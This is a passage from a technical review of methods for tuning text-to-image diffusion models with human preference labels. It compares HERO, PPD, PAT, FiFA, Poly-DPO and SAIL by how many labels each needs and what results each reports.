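| Original Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 11.9% |
| Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | None | 7.5% |
| DreamBooth | Four images chosen from the first batch | 28% |
| D3PO | About 5,000 marks | 33.3% |
| HERO | 1,152 marks and nine choices of a best image | 34.2% |

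Hiranaka and colleagues call this more than four times as efficient, but they took D3PO's result from the D3PO paper instead of rerunning the method. Different people judged the two sets of hands and may have had different standards for a normal hand. HERO's judges required exactly five fingers, exactly one thumb and a physically possible pose. HERO also started its images from noise that had already produced good hands, while D3PO started from random noise. A fairer test would run both methods with the same judges and compare them at several label counts.

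Hiranaka and colleagues estimate that each choice of a best image can take as long as 20 ordinary marks. Counting that time raises HERO's total to the equivalent of 1,332 marks and reduces its advantage over D3PO to 3.75 times.

Each mark took about half a second. At that speed, D3PO's 5,000 marks take 42 minutes and HERO's labels take about 11, so HERO saves one person roughly half an hour. Both totals are far less than the two months that trained staff spent on the ImageReward dataset. The person must also wait while the model generates images and trains, which takes at least 22 minutes over HERO's nine epochs.

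DreamBooth's result is the most surprising in the table. The method fine-tunes a model on a handful of example images, usually to teach it a particular object or person. Using four images of hands that a person had picked after looking through the first batch once, it achieved 72% of HERO's improvement over the original model. For a developer who can accept a somewhat lower success rate, most of HERO's remaining labels may not be worth collecting. With any of these methods, at least about two-thirds of the hands are still deformed.

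### Four more tasks with 512 labels

Hiranaka and colleagues tried four other prompts with strict conditions for success. For one prompt, the cat had to be black and sit inside a usable cardboard box, with no part of it passing through the sides. Three evaluators each gave 512 marks per task over eight epochs, then judged every method's images for their own run. The row for DDPO with PickScore comes from a separate test on 200 images.

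| Method | One blue rose in a vase | Black cat in a box | Narcissus and its reflection | Mountains from a train window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.4% | 42.2% | 40.6% | 41.2% |
| Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | 47.9% | 36.5% | 27.6% | 93.8% |
| DreamBooth | 47.9% | 45.3% | 85.4% | 92.2% |
| DDPO with PickScore | 71.0% | 55.5% | 61.5% | 37.5% |
| HERO | 80.7% | 75.0% | 91.2% | 99.5% |

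HERO came first on every task, but its advantage over the easiest alternative varied widely. On the mountain task, rewriting the prompt took no human labels and raised success from 41.2% to 93.8%. The rewritten prompt mentioned the train window's frame and the reflections in its glass, evidently supplying information the model had lacked. HERO, with 512 labels, scored less than six percentage points higher. On the narcissus task, DreamBooth was close behind HERO, and in a separate test of eight ways to word DreamBooth's prompts, the best wording reached 96%.

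Labels made the clearest difference on the cat and the rose, but these results also varied the most, with standard deviations of 13 and 11.5 points across the three evaluators' runs. DDPO with PickScore reached 71% on the rose without new labels, though this run lasted 50 epochs instead of eight.

On the mountain task, PickScore made the model slightly worse than the original. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that people usually prefer a landscape without a train window in front of it, so a scorer trained on general taste rewards the wrong picture. This is the best argument in their results for collecting task-specific labels, because it shows that a reward model trained on half a million judgements can be less useful than 512 judgements from someone who knows what the picture should show.

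### Where HERO's improvement comes from

Hiranaka and colleagues removed parts of the method on the narcissus task and kept the number of labels at 512.

| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| No tuning | 40% |
| 1 for good images, 0 for bad ones | 78% |
| Similarity to the good images, without a learned embedding | 76% |
| Similarity to the good images, with the learned embedding | 82% |
| Similarity to the best image, with the learned embedding | 91% |

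Using the marks directly as rewards gives about three-quarters of the improvement. This version has no learned scorer, so it is better evidence for doing without a reward model than the full method is. The graded reward adds 13 points, more than the sampling error from 200 test images would explain, but the comparison covers only one task.

The starting noise also matters. On the cat task, generating every new image from the noise that produced the single best image gave 70.8% success and made early training unstable. Splitting new images evenly between that noise and the noises that produced the other good images worked best, and fresh random noise did worse with the same number of labels. Part of HERO's efficiency therefore comes from showing the person better images to judge, as the theory of coverage predicts. D3PO could choose its starting noise the same way.

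By the four-way test, the full version of HERO belongs in the row for methods that use a learned scorer in training. Its embedding network learns from human marks and then scores the images that the generator trains on. Hiranaka and colleagues write that their approach bypasses reward-model training, but it avoids only a large reward model trained in advance. HERO's count of 512 labels includes all the human judgement behind its scorer.

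HERO's success is consistent with the idea that learning to judge images is easier than learning to generate them. Its scorer only has to identify good images for one prompt within the current batch, which is far simpler than predicting human taste in general.

### How far the training carries over

HERO optimises one prompt at a time. If every prompt needed another 512 judgements, the method would be impractical for improving a general-purpose image model, so its value depends on how well training on one prompt improves results on others.

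Hiranaka and colleagues tested this with unsafe images. They trained on the single prompt "sexy" to reduce nudity and then generated images for the 14 suggestive prompts from D3PO's safety experiment. The share of safe images rose from 57.5% to 87.0%. D3PO produced consistently safe images after training directly on those 14 prompts with 10,000 marks. HERO did less well, but it used only about 500 marks and none of the test prompts. The improvement again includes the effect of the stored noise. All the prompts share one theme, so the test doesn't show transfer to an unrelated subject.

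In a smaller demonstration of learning personal taste, one evaluator preferred green mountains and another preferred snowy ones, and each trained a separate model on the train-window prompt. When the prompt changed to a hiker looking at mountains from a hilltop, the first model still tended to produce green scenery and the second still tended to produce snow. Hiranaka and colleagues show sample images but give no success rate.

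The original model must also make a good image occasionally, because HERO raises the share of good images and can't produce a kind of image that the model never makes. If only 1% of images were good, a batch of 64 would contain none of them 53% of the time, and the person would have no good image to pick as the best. At 0.1%, this would happen 94% of the time. D3PO has the same problem, since two equally bad images give it no preference to learn from. Then a few real photographs or a better prompt may help more than any number of judgements.

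HERO's higher success rate came with slightly less diverse images than the original model's, although they were usually more diverse than DreamBooth's.

### PPD: four comparisons from a new user

Repeating HERO for every user and every prompt would be slow. *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one model on many people's choices and gives it a description of whose taste to follow. This method, PPD, needs four preference pairs from a new user and no further training.

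PPD gives the four pairs and their prompts to a vision-language model, LLaVA-OneVision, and uses the model's internal representation of them as the user's embedding $u$. New cross-attention layers pass $u$ to the image generator, Stable Cascade, whose original weights stay frozen. The training loss is Diffusion-DPO's, except that only the trained model, not the reference model, receives $u$. Because users with conflicting tastes have different values of $u$, the generator can learn both tastes instead of averaging them.

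Dang and colleagues first tried this with three artificial users, whose choices came from CLIP, an aesthetic predictor and HPSv2. One shared PPD model achieved between 54% and 77% of the score gains of three separately trained models. Sharing a model therefore works, but it follows each taste less closely than a separate model does.

PPD was also trained on real users' choices from Pick-a-Pic v2, which has about 800,000 pairs from roughly 5,000 people. It was tested on 277 users from the training data and 192 new ones, with one new prompt each. Given each user's four pairs, GPT-4o judged which of two images that user would prefer. It chose PPD's image over the original Stable Cascade's 83% of the time for known users, 78% for new users and 81% overall. The paper's abstract, however, gives an average of 76%.

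No user saw the images made for them. When Dang and colleagues checked GPT-4o against users' real choices, it agreed with them 83% of the time. If its errors were random, a measured win rate of 78% would imply that users preferred PPD 92% of the time, and a measured 83%, the highest possible, would imply 100%. More likely, the pairs in the main test were easier to judge, or GPT-4o shares a bias with PPD's training data.

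A bigger problem is that PPD was compared with Stable Cascade, which had not trained on Pick-a-Pic, so a model tuned to the average user would probably beat it as well. The win rates don't show how much of the gain comes from this general improvement and how much from personalization. Comparing images made with the user's own embedding against images made with a stranger's would separate the two. PPD can also generate with an empty embedding, which would be another good control.

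The embeddings do differ between people. A classifier trained on them placed the right user among its top 16 guesses out of 300 in 90% of cases, compared with about 5% by chance. But the embeddings include the users' prompts, so the classifier may partly recognise what people ask for instead of what they like. *PrefGen* (2025), which builds on a similar idea, uses two separate signals, one that identifies the user and another that captures preferences.

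### Personal taste on a newer model

The most informative follow-up is *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a method called PAT and tests it on Stable Diffusion 3.5. PAT leaves the generator unchanged. It gives every user a personal reward model with only 50 adjustable numbers:

$$r_u(c,x)=\lambda_u\cdot s(c,x)$$

Here $s(c,x)$ is a list of 50 scores for an image and its prompt, the same for all users, and $\lambda_u$ contains the weight that user $u$ gives to each score. The scores compress 512 visual attributes, such as art styles, colour palettes and moods. Fitting $\lambda_u$ to a user's past choices with the Bradley-Terry formula takes little computation. To make an image, PAT adjusts the starting noise in 30 steps to raise the user's reward. Each step requires generating the image again, so personalisation takes at least 30 times the usual computation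 for every image.

Bai and colleagues tested the personal rewards on 631 Pick-a-Pic users, holding back 50 choices from each. PAT predicted about 77% of these choices, compared with 69.5% when all users shared the same weights. Personal weights thus added between seven and eight percentage points, while much of the remaining accuracy came from other users' data.

These users gave far more than four comparisons each. Those with the least data had 11 to 20 pairs for fitting, and 390 of the 631 users had more than 60. Their choices also helped refine the 50 shared scores. Accuracy was 74.7% without that refinement, which is closer to a new user's situation. To help users with little data, PAT pulls each person's weights towards the average. This added about one point for users with 21 to 30 pairs but nothing for those with 11 to 20, who should have benefited most.

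In the image test, GPT-5.5 wrote a profile of each user from ten of their recorded choices, then compared images with no indication of which method had made them. It chose PAT's image over the ordinary generator's in 63.0% of comparisons. The rate was 58.5% for Bai and colleagues' own version of PPD and 55.7% for adding a written profile to the prompt.

PPD's 58.5% is far below its original 78% for new users. The newer generator is already better, which leaves less room for general improvement, and the judge and implementation also differ. Even so, the drop suggests that general quality accounted for much of the original result. In PAT's own test, its images scored about the same as the ordinary generator's on PickScore, HPS, CLIP and an aesthetic predictor, so general quality can't easily explain why the judge preferred them.

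A count of labels per user gives a misleading picture of what these methods require.

| Method | From the new user | From other people beforehand | What adapts to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERO | About 500 marks for each prompt | None | The generator's weights and the starting noise |
| PPD | 4 comparisons | About 800,000 comparisons | The embedding given to a shared generator |
| PAT | 11 or more comparisons, over 60 for most users | About 36,000 comparisons for the initial scores, plus other users' choices | 50 weights, then the starting noise of every image |

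PPD's training set contains as many labels as about 1,560 HERO runs with 512 marks each. A company with millions of users can easily spread that labelling effort across them, especially since the Pick-a-Pic data are public. A hobbyist who wants a single unusual style can also benefit from PPD if the style resembles something in the data. Otherwise, four comparisons are unlikely to convey it, and HERO's approach of starting from the person's own marks makes more sense.

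*Premier* (2026) represents a new user's taste as a weighted mixture of the tastes of users in the training data and fits only the weights. This keeps the estimate stable when the user has given few examples, but the method can't represent a taste that isn't close to any mixture of those users' tastes. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), based on 70,000 personal ratings, similarly reports that predictions remain difficult where users strongly disagree, which is where a personal model would be most useful.

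### Steering one image by choosing

Other recent methods use a person's choices to find a single picture without training the generator. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta et al., 2026) presents MultiBO, a method for someone who has a particular image in mind, such as a childhood street, and can't get any closer to it by rewriting the prompt. The person can still recognise which of several attempts is nearest.

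Each round, MultiBO shows the user several variations of the current image, and the user picks one or more that are closest to what they want. A statistical model uses these choices to estimate how much the user would like unseen variations, and how uncertain each estimate is. It then proposes a new set that balances promising variations with informative ones. To keep the search manageable, MultiBO varies a few settings inside the generator's attention layers instead of individual pixels.

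Picking one image out of four implies three pairwise preferences, so each question provides more information than an ordinary comparison. A typical session has about 50 questions. In their experiments, Rajagopalan and colleagues had a person choose a real target image, which let them check whether the method succeeded. Thirty outside volunteers compared the final images with the target, and MultiBO did better than five other methods. MultiBO uses no preference data from other people, but each session produces only one image, and the next image requires another session.

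*Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* (2026) has users click on the images they like and uses a language model to rewrite the prompt for FLUX.2-Klein, a fast recent generator. Its 15 participants received training beforehand and had to keep the same preference throughout a session. Ordinary users often change their minds once they see the options, so they may need more rounds than these participants. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tries to reduce the number of rounds by selecting the questions whose answers should reveal the most about what the user wants.

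These methods suit newer generators because they need no access to a training pipeline and can't damage the model's other abilities. HERO's mountain task shows that a better prompt is sometimes nearly enough. When the generator keeps making the same mistake whatever the prompt, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 does with hands, steering can at best find an occasional good image, and only changing the model makes good images more common.

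## Large comparison datasets and how far they can be cut

PPD needs only four comparisons from a new user because it first trains on about 800,000 from other people. Those come from Pick-a-Pic v2, the dataset used for much of the offline preference tuning of image models. Training on a carefully chosen 0.6% of it can give better results than training on all of it. However, the method that chose the 0.6% relied on a scorer trained on hundreds of thousands of human labels, so the result doesn't show that a few thousand labels are enough.

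### How users built Pick-a-Pic

Kirstain and colleagues recruited users for their app through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. They wanted people who would judge images of their own ideas, whereas paid workers would have to judge images of someone else's. After each choice, the app keeps the preferred image, replaces the rejected one and asks the user to choose again, until the user changes the prompt. One good image can win many comparisons, so the dataset has fewer independent labels than its total count.

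Users logged in with a Gmail or Discord account and could at first make at most 1,000 choices each. Kirstain and colleagues banned people who generated sexual or otherwise offensive images, ran several copies of the app at once, or chose implausibly fast. They also blocked prompts containing phrases from a list, but acknowledge that some offensive material remained.

*ViPO* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts 959,040 pairs and 58,960 prompts in version 2 of the dataset, or about 16 pairs per prompt. Removing ties leaves about 850,000 pairs. The generators include Stable Diffusion 2.1, early versions of SDXL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the dataset probably covers newer models' output poorly.

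### Noise in the labels

Most Pick-a-Pic pairs have a small preference margin, meaning PickScore gives the two images similar scores. If the true gap is 0.2, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 45% of the labels on such pairs will favour the worse image.

Other labels hide a trade-off, since an image may win for its lighting although it leaves out half the prompt. Li, Wu and colleagues scored the pairs with PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, CLIP and the LAION aesthetic score. All five favoured the same image in only 20.79% of pairs, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance. This low agreement probably exaggerates the conflict, since the scores are also sometimes wrong. The LAION score does no better than guessing on Pick-a-Pic, so including it may have roughly halved the share of pairs on which all five agreed.

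*Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) shows mathematically that reducing several aspects of quality to one label produces conflicting training updates. If an image wins despite bad hands, or loses despite good ones, Diffusion-DPO learns to favour bad hands slightly. *VisionReward* (2024) introduces a scorer that grades 18 aspects of an image, and runs DPO only on pairs where one image dominates the other across those aspects. This removes many of the conflicts, but which human choices are used for training then depends on the scorer.

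### What Diffusion-DPO gains from the full dataset

Li, Wu and colleagues tested the published Diffusion-DPO version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts. The tuned model had a PickScore of 20.95, compared with 20.57 for the original, which corresponds to a predicted 59% preference for the tuned model's images. Its score on ImageReward, which was trained on choices made by a different group of people, was 0.30, compared with 0.09 for the original. In a separate measurement of SDXL, PickScore rose from 22.23 to 22.73, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 62%.

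Prompt following improved much less. GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image shows the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, rose only from 42.3 to 43.0 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 55.6 to 58.0 for SDXL. On prompts that assign different attributes to different objects, the score for Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 4.6 to 3.8. The app's users may have chosen attractive pictures more consistently than accurate ones. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore, which was trained on the same kind of choices, sometimes gives a higher score to a prettier image that follows the prompt less closely.

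### How FiFA chooses 5,000 pairs

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced FiFA, a filter that gives every pair an importance score:

$$\text{importance}=m+0.5\,q+0.5\,\log d$$

1. PickScore rates both images, and $m$ is the absolute difference between the two scores.
2. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, grades the prompt's quality $q$ from 0 to 10. Typos, repetition, and prompts that are too easy or too hard lower the grade, and sexual content should receive a zero. The prompt "BATMAN" received a 3.
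3. A text encoder turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and $d$ is the distance from the prompt to one of its nearest neighbours. A prompt unlike the others gets a higher score.
4. FiFA ranks all pairs and keeps the top 5,000, usually with no more than five per prompt.

With these weights, two extra points of prompt quality make up for one point of margin, and doubling the distance to the neighbour adds about 0.35 to a pair's score. FiFA measures distances within the full dataset rather than the chosen subset. This is less exact, but it requires scoring each pair only once instead of searching through all possible subsets.

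Selecting by margin alone picks worse prompts, with an average grade of 5.71 compared with 6.81 for the full dataset. Adding a prompt quality term with a weight of 0.5 raised the average to 7.84.

### What the theory of optimal design supports

The justification for FiFA comes from G-optimal design, a form of optimal experimental design. Yang, Kim and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of image and prompt features, and that every measurement gives a noisy numerical reading of the reward difference within a pair. Predicting any pair's difference to within $\epsilon$, with a failure probability of $\delta$, then takes about

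$$\frac{2g}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

readings. Here $g$ measures how poorly the chosen pairs cover the kind of difference they cover worst. The best possible value of $g$ is the number of features. With 100 features, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 60,000 readings.

Pairs that differ in many ways lower $g$, which supports selecting for variety, as FiFA does. $g$ is also lower when the two images in a pair have very different features, as high-margin pairs tend to. The connection to FiFA is loose, because the theorem concerns variety in how images differ, while FiFA measures variety in the wording of prompts.

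A larger problem is that people choose between images instead of scoring them. When one image is obviously better, the choice is almost certain beforehand and reveals little about the size of the gap between them. For pairs that differ in the same way, the information in one choice is proportional to $m^2p(1-p)$, where $m$ is now the true gap and $p$ is the probability of choosing the better image.

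| Gap $m$ | Chance of choosing the better image | Information in one choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44, the maximum |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

One comparison with a gap of 1 is therefore about as informative as 20 with a gap of 0.2, which helps explain why low-margin pairs are poor training data. Comparisons become less informative again when the gap is very large, but FiFA still ranks the pairs with the largest margins first. This doesn't seem to harm its results on Pick-a-Pic, perhaps because few gaps in that dataset are large enough for the information to decline. Removing the 10% of pairs with the largest margins before filtering made the results clearly worse.

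### Results with 5,000 pairs

Yang, Kim and colleagues compared FiFA with training on all of Pick-a-Pic v2. The scores below are for Pick-a-Pic test prompts.

| Model | Training pairs | PickScore | HPSv2 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 20.82 | 26.26 | None |
| | 850,000 | 21.19 | 26.37 | 56.2 |
| | 5,000, chosen by FiFA | 21.64 | 26.95 | 13.6 |
| SDXL | None | 22.23 | 26.85 | None |
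| | 850,000 | 22.73 | 27.32 | 1,760 |
| | 5,000, chosen by FiFA | 22.76 | 27.42 | 18.3 |

FiFA more than doubled the PickScore gain for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but barely changed it for SDXL. Even so, people clearly preferred FiFA's images in the human study, which used SDXL. Twenty-four people judged images for 400 prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark, with three people per prompt. They preferred the FiFA model's image 54.8% of the time and the full-data model's image 37.0% of the time, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, FiFA won 59.7% of the time, with a margin of error of about four points if judgments of the same pair are as correlated as those of ImageReward's annotators. The PickScore gap of 0.07 on this benchmark implies a win rate of only 52%.

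This is good evidence that people like the filtered model's images at least as much. The scores are weaker evidence, because at least part of the improvement appears mainly under the scorer that selected the data. In a second experiment, FiFA filtered HPSv2's training data using margins calculated with HPSv2. The HPSv2 score rose from 26.46 with full-data training to 27.03 with FiFA for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 26.98 to 27.26 for SDXL. PickScore stayed about the same for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fell from 22.32 to 22.24 for SDXL, slightly below the untuned model's 22.28. The LAION aesthetic score, however, rose for both models.

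Yang, Kim and colleagues also varied the number of pairs that FiFA keeps. PickScore rose as the subset grew to 5,000 pairs, then declined. They suggest that smaller subsets lack variety and larger ones include too many ambiguous pairs or poor prompts. FiFA keeps the best-ranked pairs first, so every increase in size also lowers the average quality, and the decline doesn't show that extra human labels are harmful in general. Pham and colleagues found a similar decline from 5,000 to 100,000 human-labelled pairs, but they had also sorted the pairs by PickScore.

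Random subsets did worse than FiFA's, and low-margin subsets did worst. Choosing pairs by the DPO loss, by how well they represent the dataset, or by the winner's score also did worse than FiFA. Prompt quality and variety had little effect on PickScore by themselves and helped only slightly when combined with the margin. Most of FiFA's gain comes from the margin, which is calculated from PickScore.

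### More harmful images after training on all the data

The prompt-quality score has a clearer benefit for safety. Yang, Kim and colleagues generated 200 images for each of three prompts: "a woman standing", "a beautiful woman" and "a hot girl". Three of them marked each image as harmful or not, mainly looking for nudity and other offensive content, and each image took the majority label.

Training on all of Pick-a-Pic v2 raised the share of harmful images by at least 30% for every prompt, while training on FiFA's subset reduced it below the untuned model's level. The increase probably occurred because many users wanted sexual images and chose accordingly, so the model learned to produce them even when the prompt didn't ask for them. The comparisons recorded what these users liked, and the DPO loss can't distinguish that from what a public image generator should produce.

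This result gives a reason to filter a preference dataset even when computing time is no concern, though three prompts about women can't show how safe the model is overall. A developer can remove offensive prompts without a reward model, since FiFA grades prompt quality from the text alone.

### FiFA saves computing time, not human labels

FiFA's results depend on far more human judgement than the 5,000 pairs contain. The margins used to select those pairs come from PickScore, which was trained on 583,747 comparisons, so under the four-way test FiFA counts as using a learned scorer to select its data.

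FiFA's selection also makes the remaining human labels less important. If PickScore gives two images a gap of 3, it predicts that a person will choose the higher-scoring one 95% of the time. Replacing the human labels on such pairs with PickScore's predictions would therefore change few of them. The generator then learns something close to the preferences PickScore predicts, using the pairs where those predicted preferences are strongest.

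A developer could use the same idea to save labels on a new generator. The margin calculation doesn't need human labels, so the developer could run an existing scorer on unlabelled pairs and ask people to label only the clearest ones. Their labels would mostly confirm the scorer's predictions, though. For a goal that no scorer measures, such as HERO's view through a train window, the margins could lead the developer to choose the wrong pairs.

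Much of FiFA's saving in computing time comes from shorter training. FiFA trained SDXL for 100 updates with 128 pairs each, enough to go through its 5,000 pairs about two and a half times. The published full-data model took 1,000 updates. Training on a random subset for 100 updates would take about as little time, although the result would probably be worse. Yang, Kim and colleagues estimated the 1,760 GPU-hours for full-data training by timing the first 20 updates and extrapolating to 1,000.

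The two Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs also differed in their training settings. The full-data run followed the original Diffusion-DPO settings, with a learning rate of $10^{-8}$ and batches of 2,048 pairs. FiFA used a learning rate ten times as high and batches of 128. Some of the gap between 21.19 and 21.64 may therefore come from settings better suited to a short run. FiFA also outperformed random subsets, and that comparison is more useful for judging the selection itself.

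### Using noisy labels without discarding them

If noise is what limits full-data training, changing the loss might help as much as removing pairs. Li, Wu and colleagues tested this with Poly-DPO. Let $p$ be the probability that the generator's implicit reward assigns to the human choice. Poly-DPO adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$L=-\log p+\alpha(1-p)$$

Ordinary DPO gives each pair a weight of $1-p$, and the new term multiplies this by $1+\alpha p$. On Pick-a-Pic, $\alpha=8$ worked best. At that setting, the weight of a pair on which the model is undecided ($p=0.5$) rises from 0.5 to 2.5. If the model strongly disagrees with the label ($p=0.05$), the weight rises only from 0.95 to 1.33. Ordinary DPO therefore gives the second pair nearly twice the weight of the first, but Poly-DPO gives it about half, which limits the damage if the label is wrong.

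Training with Poly-DPO on the full Pick-a-Pic v2 dataset raised the PickScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 20.57 to 21.48 and its GenEval score from 42.3 to 49.9. The PickScore gain of 0.91 is more than twice Diffusion-DPO's 0.38 and slightly larger than FiFA's 0.82. The Poly-DPO and FiFA papers used different settings, so the small difference between their gains is weak evidence that Poly-DPO is better. But a developer evidently doesn't have to discard 99% of the comparisons to get most of FiFA's improvement.

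All of Poly-DPO's results on Pick-a-Pic come from automatic tests. Li, Wu and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ using prompts sampled from the same test sets as the final comparison, which may slightly inflate the method's results. Xu and colleagues' blind study of ToPO, which also reweights the Diffusion-DPO loss, provides some human evidence for the general approach.

Semi-DPO, by Liu, Li and colleagues, treats the problem as semi-supervised learning. It first trains the generator on pairs where several reward models agree, then treats the other pairs as unlabelled and has the trained generator relabel them. Liu and colleagues report that using more reward models produces a cleaner starting set and better final results. That improvement may partly reflect the human judgements used to train the extra reward models, so it doesn't show that Semi-DPO needs fewer labels overall.

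### A million pairs with machine labels

Li, Wu and colleagues argue that better data would make these corrections unnecessary. Their ViPO image dataset contains a million pairs, divided equally among aesthetics, match with the prompt, written text, pictures of people, and composition. Recent generators such as Seedream 3.0 and Qwen-Image produced many of the images, and vision-language models chose the preferred image in most pairs. In a check with 18 people, the machine labels matched the majority choice on 84.0% of image pairs, while individual people matched it on 74.9%.

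With this dataset, the best value of $\alpha$ was close to zero, which makes Poly-DPO nearly the same as ordinary DPO. Li, Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels are reliable. However, the ViPO runs started from a model already fine-tuned on the winning images, while the Pick-a-Pic runs did not. The low $\alpha$ may therefore also reflect a better starting model that needs less help with difficult pairs.

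Training on ViPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.69 to 0.83. Fine-tuning on the winning images accounted for 0.11 of this gain and DPO for 0.03. Much of the gain from fine-tuning probably comes from copying stronger generators. DPO accounted for a larger share of the gain on other tests. Accuracy at writing text inside images rose from 44% to 59% with fine-tuning and then to 70% with DPO. On DPG-Bench, which tests detailed prompts, fine-tuning had no effect and DPO raised the score from 84.2 to 87.7.

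*Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) had already found that machine labels can work about as well as human ones. It used DPO to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately on two human-labelled datasets, one of them Pick-a-Pic, and on the AI-labelled VisionPrefer. People compared each tuned model with the original. The model tuned on VisionPrefer had the highest win rate on two of the three prompt sets and was a close second on the other.

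These results suggest that clean labels and good images can matter more than whether a person supplied each label. They can't show how many labels a model needs from people, because ViPO and VisionPrefer mostly replace human labels.

### How much do additional random labels help?

A developer who collects comparisons for a new task can't begin by choosing the clearest 5,000 from 850,000, so it is more useful to know how much the model improves as the number of ordinary comparisons grows. Pham and colleagues come closest to measuring this. For each pool of 5,000 human-labelled pairs, they trained one model on 1,250 randomly chosen pairs and another on the whole pool.

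| Source of pairs | Generator | PickScore, 1,250 labels | PickScore, 5,000 labels | Predicted preference for 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 21.76 | 21.88 | 53% |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | SDXL | 22.57 | 22.84 | 57% |
| HPSv2's dataset | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 21.61 | 21.61 | 50% |
| HPSv2's dataset | SDXL | 22.48 | 22.53 | 51% |

Increasing the number of labels from 1,250 to 5,000 brought a modest improvement on Pick-a-Pic and almost none on HPSv2's data. But both pools had already been selected with PickScore, so even the random samples contained unusually clear pairs. With unfiltered labels, 1,250 might be too few to average out the noise, and increasing to 5,000 could help more. Pham and colleagues also tested between 100 and 1,250 human labels, but they filled the rest of each 5,000-pair training set with machine labels, so their experiment shows the value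 of their correction without isolating the effect of the human labels.

Scores at two dataset sizes are not enough to predict the score at a third. Suppose the gap to the best achievable PickScore halves with every fourfold increase in labels, as in the bounds of Nika and colleagues. The two Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores on Pick-a-Pic then imply a best achievable score of 22.00 and a score of 21.94 with 20,000 labels. If the gap instead falls to a quarter each time, those figures become 21.92 and 21.91. The predictions for 20,000 labels differ by only 0.03. Repeated evaluations with different random seeds vary by about 0.01, and small changes in training settings could easily hide the difference.

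Li, Wu and colleagues cover a wider range in *ViPO* and report that ordinary Diffusion-DPO stops improving as the amount of Pick-a-Pic training data grows, while Poly-DPO and better data raise the limit. The number of labels at which improvement stops therefore depends on the loss and the data. Nobody appears to have published a fitted scaling law that predicts an image model's quality from the number of randomly collected human comparisons.

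Measuring how performance changes with dataset size would require random samples of, for example, 500, 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 pairs, with several samples at each of the smaller sizes. The learning rate and length of training would need separate tuning for each size, since settings that suit 500,000 pairs may barely change a model trained on 500. People would also have to judge the results. Detecting a true win rate of 54% between models trained on neighbouring sizes takes about 1,200 independent comparisons, which is more than the 500 in the smallest training set.

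## Letting the model label its own images after a small human seed

A developer with a modest number of human comparisons can tune a generator on them, then use the tuned generator to label more pairs. *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a seed set of 50,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2 and scored close to Diffusion-DPO trained on about 800,000 pairs. The method needs no separate reward model because a DPO-trained generator can rank images by its implicit reward. The labels reflect only what the generator has already learned, including its mistakes.

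### The generator as a judge

The implicit reward of an image is roughly how much better the tuned model removes noise from it than the original model does. To compare two images, SAIL adds noise to each, has both models predict that noise, and picks the image on which the tuned model improves more over the original. A comparison based on a single noise pattern is unreliable, so SAIL averages over 10 random draws of the noise and the denoising step.

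Subtracting the original model's error is important because the raw error mostly reflects how simple a picture is. *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) generated 16 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and measured how accurately the model could denoise them. This accuracy correlated at about −0.75 with the images' complexity, estimated from compressed file size. It ranked a correct image above an incorrect one for the same prompt 48% of the time on GenEval and 51% on a test of written text, no better than guessing. A plain background is easy for both the tuned and the original model to denoise, so the subtraction should remove much of the advantage it gives.

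Even after the subtraction, the implicit reward doesn't weight every denoising step equally. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) divided the steps into ten ranges and measured the average size of the implicit reward in each, using 500 Pick-a-Pic v2 pairs per range. It was smaller at the early steps, which settle an image's layout, than at the later ones, which add texture. SAIL's average over random steps may therefore favour good texture over good layout.

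*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that, in language models, DPO's implicit reward did worse than separately trained reward models both when the prompts came from a new source and when the answers came from a different model. This is another reason for caution about SAIL, which uses the implicit reward on new prompts and new images at once.

### SAIL step by step

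1. Diffusion-DPO tunes the original model on 50,000 randomly chosen human-labelled pairs.
2. The tuned model generates eight images for each of 10,000 new prompts.
3. The implicit reward ranks the eight images.
4. The best and worst of the eight become a new preference pair, and SAIL discards the other six.
5. SAIL mixes the new pairs with human pairs from the seed set, at a stated ratio of human to generated pairs of 0.25.
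6. DPO trains the model on this mixture, using the model from the start of the round as the reference model.
7. Each later round repeats steps 2 to 6 with 20,000 further prompts.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 went through three rounds and SDXL through two. The three rounds used 50,000 prompts with eight generated images each, or 400,000 images in total. Ranking eight images takes 160 noise predictions (10 draws × 8 images × 2 models), while generating them in 50 steps each takes at least 400. SAIL therefore needs fewer human labels but more computing time, most of it for generation.

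### Results by round

These scores are for Pick-a-Pic's validation prompts.

| Model | Training | Human pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
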